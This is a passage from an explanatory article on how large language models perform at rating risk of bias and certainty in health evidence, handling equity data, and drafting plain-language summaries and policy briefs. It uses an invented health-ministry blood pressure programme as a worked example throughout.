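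LLMs also have trouble deriving an overall rating from their answers to the signalling questions. Claude answered 83% of these questions correctly, but for trials where the reviews assessed the effect of assignment, only 57.5% of its overall ratings matched Cochrane's. Huang, Tang and colleagues tested whether newer models' ratings follow from their own answers, regardless of whether the answers are right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was almost perfect at recognising which questions applied, but was consistent at every level for only 45% of results. They call this a "catastrophic" compounding of errors. Most of the inconsistency comes from one domain, deviations from the intended interventions, where Gemini's rating followed from its answers only 58% of the time, compared with 88% to 99% in the other four. Multiplying the five rates together gives 47%, close to the observed 45%.

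This is easy to fix, because the RoB 2 flow chart is a fixed set of rules that ordinary software can apply. The LLM answers the signalling questions and the software works out the ratings. When Huang, Lai and colleagues did this with Claude's answers, the share of overall ratings that matched the panel's rose from 70% to 90% for the effect of adhering. But the panel had rated all 20 trials as high risk, so the gain only means that more ratings came out as high. For the effect of assignment, where ratings varied, the share that matched stayed at 65%.

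### Is a consistent tool better than inconsistent people?

Huang, Lai and colleagues suggest that LLMs could reduce disagreement among reviewers by applying the same standard to every study. This is a reasonable hope, since a trial's rating shouldn't depend on who read it.

So far, though, LLMs haven't been especially consistent with RoB 2. The models that Nyrhi and colleagues tested agreed with their own earlier ratings with kappas of 0.34 to 0.52, below the 0.56 between different people on Gandhi and colleagues' panel. Other models were more consistent. O3-mini gave the same domain rating 89% of the time, with kappas from 0.39 for deviations to 0.86 for randomisation. Claude repeated its ratings 85% of the time on average, but less than 70% of the time for the overall rating for the effect of assignment.

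A perfectly consistent tool could still be too harsh. In Gandhi and colleagues' study, o3 rated 34% of trials as having a high risk of bias, compared with 22% for the panel and 12% for the original review authors. The prompt may explain much of o3's higher rate, because it told o3 to rely strictly on what each paper reported, while the panel also checked trial registers. The review authors may have been too lenient, since a low risk of bias makes their conclusions look stronger. We don't know which of the three was closest to the truth.

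At those rates, o3 would rate about 14 of the ministry's 40 trials as high risk, and the review authors would rate about 5 that way. Suppose the trials have equal weight and the team lowers certainty by one level whenever high-risk trials make up more than a quarter of the total. The team would then lower certainty if it used o3's ratings, but not if it used the review authors' ratings. After the first reviewer's deduction for the missing nurses, certainty would end at low instead of moderate, and the ministry would get a pilot instead of a national programme. When two people disagree, they at least find out that the case is doubtful. If every review team used the same harsh tool, no such disagreement would alert them, and promising programmes would look doubtful everywhere.

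People can also become more consistent by agreeing on rules. In a later study, Minozzi and colleagues found that reviewers applied RoB 2 more reliably when they had written instructions for using it. The ministry's team could write down, for instance, how to treat readings from automatic cuffs when the workers using them know the patient's group. The reviewers and the LLM would then follow the same rule, which outsiders could read and dispute.

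Speed is a stronger argument for using the LLM. Claude took 1.9 minutes per trial and people took 31.5, so one reviewer would need about 21 hours for the ministry's 40 trials. The team could use the LLM as it would in screening, with one person assessing every trial and a second settling that person's disagreements with the LLM. But if they disagree as often as in these tests, this may not save the second person much time.

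### AI and GRADE ratings

Fewer studies have tested AI on GRADE. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) compares URSE, a system that applies a simplified version of GRADE, with the published ratings in 115 Cochrane reviews. URSE matched 63% of those ratings, with a kappa of 0.44. It was 97% accurate on the number of participants, which it uses to judge imprecision, and 73% accurate on risk of bias. None of the reported measures concerns indirectness. Without one, a system like this would miss the only reason to lower the ministry's rating and would leave the evidence at high certainty. The researchers advise against full automation.

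LLMs seem to judge the strength of evidence poorly when asked directly. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested 22 open-weight models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect, on clinical claims with known evidence grades. The models' stated grades were no better than chance. A simple statistical method applied to their internal activity did better, scoring 72 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The models had at most 70 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better, and grading a single claim differs from grading a set of trials.

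*GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026) explains why a person has to be involved from the start. Gordon Guyatt helped create GRADE, and his group is building an AI tool to rate certainty. He lists what the reviewer must specify for the tool, including the review question, the source for patients' baseline risk, the smallest worthwhile effect for each outcome, and how much of the evidence must come from high-risk trials before the rating drops. In the ministry examples above, the last two are 3 mmHg and a quarter of the weight. Once a person has made these choices, software can apply them the same way every time. Guyatt thinks moving from evidence to recommendations is still well beyond current AI, though he says this may change.

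The GRADE Working Group, which maintains the system, is taking a similar approach. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's official tool, GRADErater, which uses explicit decision rules under human oversight. The group is still evaluating the first version. One of the tool's principles is to follow current guidance, which isn't trivial. The group's *GRADE Handbook* carries a notice that a newer GRADE Book is replacing it section by section, and a general-purpose LLM may have learned from both. Some developers have already automated the whole step. Cruz and colleagues mention meta-pipe, a set of AI agents that produces GRADE ratings and a finished manuscript. Its makers have published no validation data.

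### Trials that may not be genuine

RoB 2 and GRADE both assume that the trial took place roughly as reported. Someone who invents a trial can describe perfect randomisation, no missing patients and a matching protocol, and get a low-risk rating in every domain. If one of the ministry's trials has 10% of the weight and reports an invented benefit of 14 mmHg, removing it lowers the pooled effect from 5 mmHg to 4 mmHg.

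A journal later retracted one of the 29 trials in Lai, Lin and Liu's study. Across two attempts, o3-mini had matched Cochrane on 9 of the 10 domain judgements it made for that trial. High agreement about risk of bias doesn't show that a trial is trustworthy, because neither o3-mini nor Cochrane was checking for that.

Reviewers need separate checks for whether a randomised trial is trustworthy. INSPECT-SR, a tool for making these checks in systematic reviews, covers four areas. Reviewers look for retractions and published expressions of concern. They examine how the researchers ran and registered the trial, including whether they had ethical approval. They check the text and figures for problems, such as passages copied from another paper. Finally, they look for results that are impossible or hard to believe. For example, a paper cannot be right that 31% of 25 patients dropped out, because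 7 patients would be 28% and 8 would be 32%.

Software can do this arithmetic and search for retractions across all 40 trials in minutes, but working out what a problem means takes longer. The 31% could be a typing error, or the authors might have left someone out of the total without saying so. A reviewer would normally ask them for an explanation or the original data. If they don't reply, the team has to decide whether to exclude the trial. If the trial stays in, the ministry could hire people because of invented results, but excluding it could discard an honest trial and damage its authors' reputations. The team should decide in advance what would justify exclusion, publish its reasons, and show the pooled result both with and without the trial.

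## Equity: who benefits and who is missing from the evidence

Even if the ministry's 40 trials are genuine and the review team has pooled them correctly, the result is an average, and a programme that works on average can still leave some people further behind. Health inequities are avoidable and unfair differences in health. An equity analysis examines which groups bear most of the problem, whether the programme reaches them and works as well for them as for others, and whether anyone has studied them.

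### How a programme can help everyone and widen the gap

In a new invented example, 10% of adults with high blood pressure in richer districts have a stroke over ten years, compared with 20% in poorer districts. A programme of visits by health workers cuts the risk by 25% for anyone who uses it, rich or poor. But 80% of people in richer districts use it and only 30% in poorer ones, perhaps because the visits happen while day labourers are at work.

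new risk = old risk × (1 − uptake × 25%)

The risk falls to 8% in the richer districts and 18.5% in the poorer ones. Both groups are better off, but the gap between them grows from 10 percentage points to 10.5. The table compares this with two other patterns of uptake, assuming the two groups have equal populations.

| Uptake (richer, poorer) | Risk, richer | Risk, poorer | Average risk | Gap (points) | Ratio |
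|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 10% | 20% | 15% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 80%, 30% | 8% | 18.5% | 13.25% | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| 30%, 55% | 9.25% | 17.25% | 13.25% | 8 | 1.9 |
| 80%, 60% | 8% | 17% | 12.5% | 9 | 2.1 |

The pooled effect of 25% is correct in every row because it describes only people who use the programme, regardless of uptake. Trials that measure the effect of offering the programme include only average uptake. The second and third rows have the same average risk, although the gap widens in one and narrows in the other.

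Oxman, Lavis and colleagues (2009) note in *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 10* that better-off groups take up many effective anti-smoking programmes more readily, which can widen differences in smoking. Welch, Akl and colleagues (2017) cite a review in *GRADE equity guidelines 3* in which higher tobacco prices and taxes reduced inequities in smoking, while mass media campaigns were more likely to worsen them.

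### Checklists for equity

Reviewers can't plan to compare groups they haven't thought of, so many use a list called PROGRESS, which Evans and Brown introduced in 2003. *Applying an equity lens to interventions* (O'Neill, Tabish and colleagues, 2014) explains that the letters stand for place of residence; race, ethnicity, culture and language; occupation; gender and sex; religion; education; socioeconomic status; and social capital, which is roughly the support people get from those around them. A later version, PROGRESS-Plus, adds personal characteristics such as age and disability, features of relationships such as having parents who smoke, and temporary disadvantages such as having just left hospital. The list is a reminder, and not every item will matter for every programme.

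PRISMA is the standard checklist of what a systematic review should report. *PRISMA-Equity 2012 Extension* (Welch, Petticrew and colleagues, 2012) added items for reviews that focus on equity. Authors should explain how they defined disadvantage, how they expected the programme to affect inequities, and how far the findings apply to disadvantaged people. They should also present both relative and absolute differences between groups, because the same relative effect can mean different absolute benefits. For example, vitamin A supplements reduced young children's deaths by 24% in relative terms, which meant 22 fewer deaths per 1,000 children in a high-risk population and 3 fewer in a medium-risk one.

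The GRADE guidance lists five ways to consider equity when rating evidence:

| Method | In the ministry's review |
|---|---|
| Treat equity as an outcome | Report the gap in stroke risk between districts |
| Include outcomes that matter to disadvantaged groups | Count wages lost while waiting for a visit |
| Compare relative effects | Check whether visits cut risk by 25% in both kinds of district |
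| Compare baseline risks and absolute effects | Report 25 strokes prevented per 1,000 users in richer districts and 50 in poorer ones |
| Judge indirectness | Note that all 40 trials took place in cities |

When a treatment's relative effect differs between groups, the choice of treatment can change. Welch, Akl and colleagues describe ALLHAT, a trial of blood pressure drugs with 18,102 participants, 35% of them Black. Among Black patients, strokes were 51% more common in those who started on an ACE inhibitor than in those who started on a calcium channel blocker. An American guideline therefore recommended different first drugs for Black patients. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, which made it more credible.

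However, relative effects are usually similar across populations, and many apparent differences between subgroups are due to chance. In the ministry's example, the relative effect is the same everywhere, but the gap still widens. None of the five methods explicitly covers uptake, so the team also needs to ask, as Oxman and colleagues advise, how to implement a programme without increasing inequities. Trials are a poor source of this information. Welch, Akl and colleagues recommend taking baseline risks from observational data on the actual population, and uptake data would have to come from similar sources, such as clinic records and household surveys. A review limited to randomised trials will miss most of this evidence, even if an AI tool screens the trials accurately.

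### What reviews already leave out

Human reviewers set a low standard for analysing equity. *Systematic Evaluation of How Indicators of Inequity and Disadvantage Are Measured* (2025) examined 363 Cochrane reviews on population health. Only 21 used PROGRESS or PROGRESS-Plus. In 165 reviews, the review teams planned to compare effects between at least one pair of PROGRESS-Plus groups. They did so in 63, and cited insufficient data in 100 of the other 102.

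Much of the gap in equity evidence starts in the trials, and an LLM can't extract results that researchers never published. Oxman and colleagues cite a finding that only 10% of controlled trials assessed effects across socioeconomic groups. That figure is old, but recent reviews point the same way. *Equity and inclusion in UK adult social care*, a review of trials, found that none analysed results by socioeconomic category and only two reported anything about participants' finances.

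Reviews leave out some of the subgroup results that trials report. Welch, Akl and colleagues say there is evidence of this underreporting. AI could make it worse or help to correct it.

### How AI can lose equity evidence

AI tools may work less well on studies unlike those used to develop them. In *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis*, written for Cochrane, JBI and two similar organisations, Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025) warn of possible bias because developers may have trained or tested a tool only on English-language or open-access papers, but they don't measure this bias.

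A single sensitivity figure could easily hide the problem. Suppose 8 of the ministry's 40 trials are in Spanish and took place in poor neighbourhoods. A screener keeps 31 of the 32 English-language trials but only 5 of the 8 Spanish ones. Its overall sensitivity is 90%, well above the CESAR project's 80% minimum, but it has lost more than a third of the evidence from poor neighbourhoods. A test on English-language papers alone would have shown 97% sensitivity. Evaluators should therefore report sensitivity by language and setting, although an estimate from only eight Spanish trials would be rough.

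A team in a hurry may read only the open-access papers its tool can fetch. It is unclear which populations would lose most from this.

Qualitative studies and local reports are also easy to overlook. A charity's report on why day labourers miss health visits could explain the 30% uptake, but it probably isn't in MEDLINE. The PRISMA extension recommends searching theses, unpublished reports and databases outside health, such as those on transport. An AI tool won't find these sources if it searches only journal articles, and it won't help much if the protocol excludes them.

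Recognising qualitative research seems to be the easier part. *The FAIR database* (Zhao, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) describes a public collection of research on health inequalities that software labels automatically. In a test, the classifier found 95% of the qualitative studies, and 89% of the studies it labelled as qualitative were. But half the records in that test were qualitative. If only 1% were, the same error rates would reduce the 89% to about 7%.

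Zhao and colleagues' results for PROGRESS-Plus were much worse. They took 1,978 studies that earlier reviews had labelled by category and trained BERT, an older language model, to predict the labels from titles and abstracts. Recall averaged 53% across the categories, and precision averaged 61%. The table shows some of the categories.

| Category | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 79% | 76% |
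| Place of residence | 76% | 76% |
| Socioeconomic status | 69% | 61% |
| Education | 59% | 59% |
| Occupation | 24% | 44% |
| Social capital | 21% | 57% |

An official who used these labels to look for research on occupation would find about a quarter of it, and might conclude that hardly anyone had studied the subject. The classifier did worst mainly on topics where it had few examples to learn from, so it is most likely to miss research on neglected topics.

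This result doesn't show how well an LLM would perform. Zhao and colleagues say that LLMs have performed strongly on similar tasks. The test also put the classifier at a disadvantage, because an abstract may not mention information that the earlier reviewers found in the full paper. Zhao and colleagues have published their labels, so someone could run the same test with a current LLM and full texts.

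A more recent test used an LLM, but only for screening. In *An AI enhanced targeted literature review workflow to support inclusive research practices* (2025), a conference abstract, GPT-4 wrongly excluded three eligible articles. Its sensitivity was 97% and its specificity was 71%, after the researchers had refined the workflow through five phases. These results suggest that an LLM can find papers for a review on inclusion, but extracting results for each group from those papers is a different task.

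LLMs may miss equity data when they extract results from trial reports. When Li and colleagues tested LLMs on data extraction, most of the errors were omissions, and recall improved when the prompt named the outcomes. If the ministry's extraction form has a field for "the effect on blood pressure", the LLM will probably return one number per trial, even where the report also gives results by income. This is an inference, because Li and colleagues didn't test equity data separately.

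### When silence looks like "no difference"

A trial report that doesn't mention income gives no information about whether the programme works for poor people. A summary can easily misreport this as "no differences were found", which readers will find reassuring. How often LLMs make this mistake is an open question, but both people and LLMs are more likely to make it when an extraction form offers only "yes" and "no" for differences between groups.

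Even a trial that does compare the groups can mislead. Suppose one of the ministry's trials has 100 people in each arm, of whom 20 come from poor households. The visits lower blood pressure by 5 mmHg in better-off households and do nothing in poor ones. With a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, the standard error of the difference between the two effects is

√(15²/20 + 15²/20 + 15²/80 + 15²/80) ≈ 5.3 mmHg

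The trial would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in six. In the other five, an LLM could accurately extract "no significant difference by income" about a programme that does not help poor people at all. Oxman and colleagues warn about this kind of false negative. They also advise comparing the effects in the two groups directly. Checking whether each effect is significant on its own is a mistake, because the smaller group may have too few people for its effect to reach significance.

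The form can distinguish these cases. In *Who gets included?*, a 2026 review of digital and decentralised mental health trials, four people coded each PROGRESS-Plus item as reported, not reported or unclear. For results, the ministry's team could also ask for the size of any difference and its confidence interval. Welch, Akl and colleagues recommend leaving an empty row in the summary table if no trial reports an important equity outcome, so that the panel can see what is missing. An American guideline on water fluoridation similarly reported that three studies gave inconsistent results on socioeconomic differences in tooth decay.

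### What AI could bring back in

AI could also recover evidence that teams now leave out because it takes too long to collect. If only 4 of the 40 trials contribute results by income, and all have the same make-up as the trial described above, the standard error of the pooled difference is about 2.7 mmHg. The review would then detect the programme's failure in poor households only about half the time. With all 40 trials, the standard error is 0.8 mmHg and the review would almost certainly detect the failure.

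An LLM could search all 40 reports again just for results by income, at very little cost. Where a report doesn't include them, someone has to ask the researchers. The 27 or so hours that an LLM might save the ministry's team on extraction would be enough time to email many of them.

When extracting data takes little effort, it is also easier to find differences that aren't real. If a team compares groups in each of nine PROGRESS-Plus categories and the programme works equally well for everyone, there is a 37% chance of at least one falsely significant result (1 − 0.95⁹, if the tests are independent). The team should therefore choose a few comparisons in the protocol and explain why it expects a difference in each. Oxman and colleagues point out that the overall result may be a better estimate of the effect in a subgroup than the subgroup's own result.

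Translation is perhaps the strongest equity argument for AI. A team with no Spanish speaker may restrict its review to English, which excludes all eight Spanish trials in the example. A screener that kept five of them would be an improvement. With machine translation, the team could screen and extract the Spanish reports like any others, then ask a Spanish speaker to check the passages that determine eligibility and the main result, which might take an hour per trial instead of a day.

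Cochrane's rules for translating its own reviews suggest what checks AI-assisted translation needs. A translator who knows the language and the subject must revise every AI-assisted translation. Cochrane warns that LLMs are more likely than conventional machine translation to make unintended changes, and advises against using AI for language pairs where quality problems persist. A team translating studies only to extract data could reasonably check less, because it won't publish the translation and the numbers in tables need no translating. But translation tools are often weakest in languages with little written text online, and some of the poorest citizens the ministry serves may speak one of these languages. The same tools could translate the draft question and findings so that these citizens can comment on them, provided someone fluent checks the result.

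### Deciding which inequalities count

An LLM could fill in a table of PROGRESS-Plus items for all 40 trials, and a spreadsheet could calculate the gap at any level of uptake. Even if these tools made no errors, people would still have to decide which differences are unfair. The PRISMA extension describes equity and disadvantage as "normative concepts", so each review has to define them. For example, few people would call it unjust in itself that older people have more strokes than younger people, but many would call it unjust if clinics turned older patients away.

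The ministry restricted its stroke question to rural districts, presumably because officials thought rural people had the stronger claim. But that rule includes wealthy landowners and excludes people in city slums. A rule based on household income would fit better if the concern is poverty, though the rural rule would fit a concern about distance from a clinic. Officials should settle this with people from the districts concerned when they choose the question. The protocol is a good place to record the answer, and according to Cochrane's *Spotlight On Equity*, all new Cochrane protocols will include a heading for equity.

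They also have to choose how to measure the gap. In the last row of the uptake table, where 60% of people in poorer districts use the programme, the gap narrows from 10 points to 9, but the relative risk in poorer districts rises from 2 to 2.1. An official who cares most about the number of extra strokes in poorer districts would call this progress, but one who cares about relative disadvantage might not.

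The choice is hardest when narrowing the gap means preventing fewer strokes. Suppose it costs 20 per person to reach people in richer districts and 60 in poorer ones, where homes are far apart. With 600,000 to spend, the ministry could reach 30,000 people in richer districts and prevent 750 strokes, or reach 10,000 in poorer districts and prevent 500. If the cost in poorer districts fell below 40, spending the money there would both prevent more strokes and narrow the gap. Better cost data might therefore remove the dilemma. If it doesn't, the panel has to weigh whether a fairer distribution is worth 250 additional strokes, alongside the other considerations in its recommendation.

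## Drafting the policy brief and deciding what to recommend

Before a panel can weigh a fairer distribution against preventing more strokes, the ministry's analysts have to write up the evidence in a policy brief. An evidence brief usually has four parts, only one of which comes mainly from systematic reviews.

| Part | What the ministry's brief would cover | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | How many rural adults have high blood pressure, and how many get treatment | Household surveys and clinic records |
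| Options | Health workers, pharmacists, combination pills or a salt limit | Officials and the people affected |
| Evidence on each option | Benefits, harms and costs, and how certain each estimate is | Systematic reviews |
| Implementation | What could go wrong, such as a shortage of blood pressure cuffs | Qualitative studies and local staff |

An LLM given the finished review can draft the evidence on health workers, because the review contains the pooled effect, the certainty rating and the reasons for it. It can also turn the analysts' notes on the other parts into readable prose. But the review of 40 trials contains nothing about pharmacists or salt. If the analysts ask for all four options anyway, the LLM will probably fill the gap with what it learned in training, and it may cite papers that don't exist. The analysts need a review for each option, or a sentence in the brief saying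 that they don't have one.

Thomas and Hair classify text drafting as a use of AI that needs verification, so a person has to check the draft itself, however well the tool has done in tests. The numbers are fairly easy to check, but it is harder to check whether the draft gives the right impression.

### Why a summary isn't a synthesis

One of Thomas and Hair's slides reads, in full, "Summarisation is not synthesis". Summarising means restating what each study reported in fewer words, while synthesis means working out what the studies show together, which requires deciding how much weight to give each one.

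Suppose three trials of health workers found the following:

| People in the trial | Fall in blood pressure (mmHg) |
|---|---|
| 60 | 12 |
| 100 | 9 |
| 4,000 | 2 |

An LLM asked to summarise the three reports might write that blood pressure fell by 2 to 12 mmHg and that most trials found a large benefit. Both statements are true. But if patients vary equally in all three trials, each trial's weight is proportional to its size, and the pooled effect is

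(60 × 12 + 100 × 9 + 4,000 × 2) / 4,160 ≈ 2.3 mmHg

This is below the 3 mmHg the ministry thinks is worth paying for. Someone doing a synthesis would also ask whether the two small trials were at high risk of bias, and whether other small trials with disappointing results went unpublished.

This mistake is most likely when a tool goes straight from a question to a paragraph about individual papers. When an LLM drafts from a finished review, people have already weighed the studies, and the LLM only has to preserve their conclusions.

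Giving the LLM the whole review is safer than giving it just the abstract. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an LLM rate how strongly papers stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. Authors tended to be most cautious in the discussion, except in the social sciences and humanities. An LLM made these ratings, so they are only suggestive.

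### How LLM summaries broaden findings

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category of people instead of those in the study, used the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, "visits lowered blood pressure among 300 adults in the capital" is a restricted conclusion, while "visits lower blood pressure" is a generalised one.

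Of the 100 original medical abstracts, 20% had a generalised conclusion. The table shows the share of LLM summaries of those abstracts that had one, first when the LLM was simply asked for a summary and then when it was also told not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
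| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely in every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and nobody knows why. Setting the temperature to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%, but many chat interfaces don't let users change this setting.

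For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research. The conclusions in these summaries were not significantly broader than those in the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the expert ones. The experts were writing for other experts, though, and a university press office might have generalised more.

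Many of the changes are mild, so the rates are less alarming than they look. In one example, a finding that coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats became a statement that it "does not significantly increase" them. The most dangerous change for a policy brief, from describing a result to recommending an action, was rare. It appeared in 0.5% to 5% of summaries from the four older models for which Peters and Chin-Yee break down the types of change. The reverse change was usually more common.

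They also suggest using Claude to summarise science, because none of the Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. This is weaker support than it sounds, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4.5 had almost the same rate (40% and 41%), but only ChatGPT-4.5 differed significantly from the abstracts.

The newest of these models date from early 2025, so the rates may be out of date. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports a more recent accuracy check, in which five models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi families wrote abstracts for the researchers' own unpublished paper, and the researchers listed the errors. The check used only one paper, and a list of errors doesn't show how often newer models broaden a correct finding.

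### Trials of AI-drafted summaries and briefs

Cochrane reviews come with plain-language summaries for readers without a research background, and researchers have tested how well LLMs write them. An early test, *The use of a large language models to create plain language summaries*, found major errors in three of ten drafts. All three gave the wrong total number of participants.

Later results are better. Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, had ChatGPT-4o write summaries for 18 reviews from their abstracts. Assessors compared these with the published human versions without knowing who had written each one. The assessors would have submitted 64% of the ChatGPT summaries and 36% of the human ones. The percentages that adequately described the limitations of the evidence were also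 64% and 36%.

This seems to conflict with Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that human summaries were more careful. The instructions probably explain part of the difference. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues built a long prompt from Cochrane's guidance and revised it after early versions led ChatGPT to invent, omit or alter content. They also checked whether each summary described the limitations, while Peters and Chin-Yee measured how broad the conclusions were, and a summary that describes the limitations can still draw conclusions that are too broad. Two of the study's co-authors applied the checklist. Even so, the published summaries fell short on limitations about two thirds of the time, so human drafts aren't a high standard either.

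The largest of these tests, *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews* (Devane, Pope and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 465 adults to read either three summaries that ChatGPT had drafted and people had checked, or three published summaries written by people. Readers scored 88.9% on comprehension with the AI-assisted summaries and 89.0% with the human ones. The checkers had found and corrected numerical errors before the trial, so the result doesn't support using unchecked drafts. The trial also didn't measure how much time the AI saved.

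There is less evidence on policy briefs. *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 LLMs on tasks involved in turning a scientific paper into a brief. It found that standard scores, which compare a draft's wording with an expert's, do not capture the quality of the writing. Its benchmark draws on 85 expert-written briefs, each about a single paper, from journals such as *Nature Energy* and the *Journal of Health and Social Behavior*. An LLM could do well on this benchmark without being able to compare four options backed by evidence of different quality, as the ministry's brief must.

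It is also unclear whether such tools change what officials decide. A trial planned in Sri Lanka, *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, will give economic policymakers access to an AI evidence platform. Its entry in the AEA RCT Registry describes the effect on their use of evidence as untested. The trial is due to end in January 2028.

### Three wordings of one finding

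One reviewer rated the ministry's evidence as low certainty for rural districts, because nurses supported the health workers in all 40 city trials. A brief could report this finding in several ways:

| | Wording | Policy it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Paid health workers may lower blood pressure in rural districts. It fell by 5 mmHg in trials, but these took place in cities with weekly supervision by nurses, and the effect without nurses could be much smaller. | A pilot in a few districts, or a budget for nurses |
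| Incomplete | In 40 trials, paid health workers lowered blood pressure by 5 mmHg. | A national programme with no plan for nurses |
| Overstated | Paid health workers lower blood pressure, and every rural district should hire them. | A national programme with no plan for nurses and no evaluation |

The incomplete wording is the easiest to miss, because anyone who checks it against the review will find that both numbers are right. Peters and Chin-Yee's method would miss it too, classing it as restricted because it is in the past tense and describes particular trials. The method would class the faithful wording as generalised, because it is in the present tense and covers health workers in general, even though it says "may". A brief has to generalise to some extent, since the minister is deciding what to do next year. A better test for briefs would check whether the draft keeps the certainty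 rating and the reason for it.

Suppose the ministry acts on the incomplete wording and hires health workers to visit 50,000 people, at 20 per person per year. If the effect is halved without nurses, the ministry will spend 1 million a year on a 2.5 mmHg reduction, which it had decided was too small. A pilot could randomly assign 1,000 people to visits and 1,000 to usual care. The visits would cost 20,000. With a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, the pilot would measure the effect to within about 1.3 mmHg, which is precise enough to tell 2.5 from 5.

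Nesta, a British innovation foundation that has built an AI evidence tool for policymakers, warns that fluent summaries can make weak or context-specific evidence seem more certain than it is. Summaries can also make evidence seem less certain than it is. *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness* gives "It is unclear if intervention has an effect on outcome" as the suggested wording for very low certainty. Using that wording for the ministry's finding, which is of low rather than very low certainty, might lead officials to drop a promising programme without piloting it.

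One way to prevent both mistakes is to have ordinary software, rather than the LLM, choose the word that expresses certainty. The review team has already rated the certainty of the evidence, so the software can insert the matching word ("may" for low, "probably" for moderate) and the LLM can write the text around it. A person still has to make sure that the nurses are mentioned in the same paragraph.

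### From evidence to a recommendation

An evidence brief normally sets out options without recommending one. The panel chooses, and can use GRADE's Evidence-to-Decision framework, a form with a list of criteria that members work through before they vote or agree on a recommendation.

To see how the criteria work, suppose a neighbouring country is considering the same programme. It is relying on the same 40 trials and has just as few rural nurses, but it already pays health workers to visit every village for vaccinations.

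| Criterion | Question | The ministry | The neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | How much would it help? | 5 mmHg in cities, perhaps half that in villages | The same |
| Harms | What could go wrong? | Some patients stay on too high a dose and feel faint | The same |
| Certainty | How sure is the panel that the effect is worthwhile? | Low | Moderate |
| Values | How much do people care about each outcome? | Patients disagree about whether fewer strokes justify daily pills | Most patients want to avoid a stroke above all |
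| Cost | What would it use up? | 20 per person, for new staff | 5 per person, for extra time from existing staff |
| Equity | Who would gain most? | Day labourers would miss the visits | Visits already take place in the evening |
| Acceptability | Would the people involved go along with it? | Nurses object to unsupervised care | Nurses helped to plan it |
| Feasibility | Could the country run it? | Villages lack cuffs and a way to pay staff | Both are in place |

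The certainty differs because the two countries need different effects to justify the cost. The ministry requires at least 3 mmHg to justify spending 20 per person. If the neighbour values each mmHg as much as the ministry does, it needs only a quarter of that, or 0.75 mmHg, to justify spending 5 per person. The effect would have to shrink by 85% between city and village before the visits stopped being worth the money there. Even the reviewer who thinks the effect could easily fall by half might be fairly confident that it won't fall that far.

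The neighbour's panel could reasonably make a strong recommendation to add blood pressure checks to every round of visits. A strong recommendation means the panel is confident that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks for nearly everyone affected, so officials can adopt it as policy in most circumstances. The ministry's panel would more likely make a conditional recommendation, perhaps for a pilot with evening visits. "Conditional" means the balance of benefits and drawbacks is close, uncertain or dependent on circumstances, so officials should discuss the recommendation before acting, and some districts may have good reasons to choose differently.

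The strength of a recommendation depends on more than the certainty of the evidence. Even if the ministry had high-certainty evidence of a 5 mmHg reduction in its own villages, its panel might make only a conditional recommendation because the money could staff several maternity clinics instead.

An LLM could fill in much of the table, for example by extracting costs or summarising interviews with nurses. But the framework has no formula for combining the criteria, so two panels could agree on every cell in the ministry's column and still disagree about whether the nurses' objection should delay the programme.

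Using such a framework seems to be associated with better guidelines. *Evidence‐to‐Decision Frameworks* describes a comparison of 66 guidelines from 17 countries, in which those that used one scored higher in every domain of two standard quality checklists. This association doesn't establish that the frameworks improved the guidelines, because organisations with the staff to complete one probably do other things well too, and the checklists partly measure the kind of explanation that the framework requires.

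### AI in guideline panels

Researchers have begun to compare LLMs' recommendations with those of expert panels. In *AI-assisted assessment of the IFSO consensus on obesity management medications*, an LLM's judgements matched an expert consensus on 29 of 31 statements about using obesity drugs alongside surgery. The researchers point out that LLMs don't deliberate as a panel does. On a panel, for example, a health worker can explain that labourers are never home at noon, and the other members may change the proposal.

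LLMs and guideline panels seem to disagree most where the evidence is weakest. *Lessons Learned From AI-Assisted Guideline Generation in Parastomal Hernia Repair* compared an LLM's output with the European Hernia Society's guideline on hernias that form beside a surgical opening in the abdomen. The LLM closely reproduced several analytical parts of the guideline when the researchers restricted it to a fixed body of evidence and an explicit method. But it tended to draft conditional recommendations where the certainty of the evidence was very low, while the panel stayed neutral.

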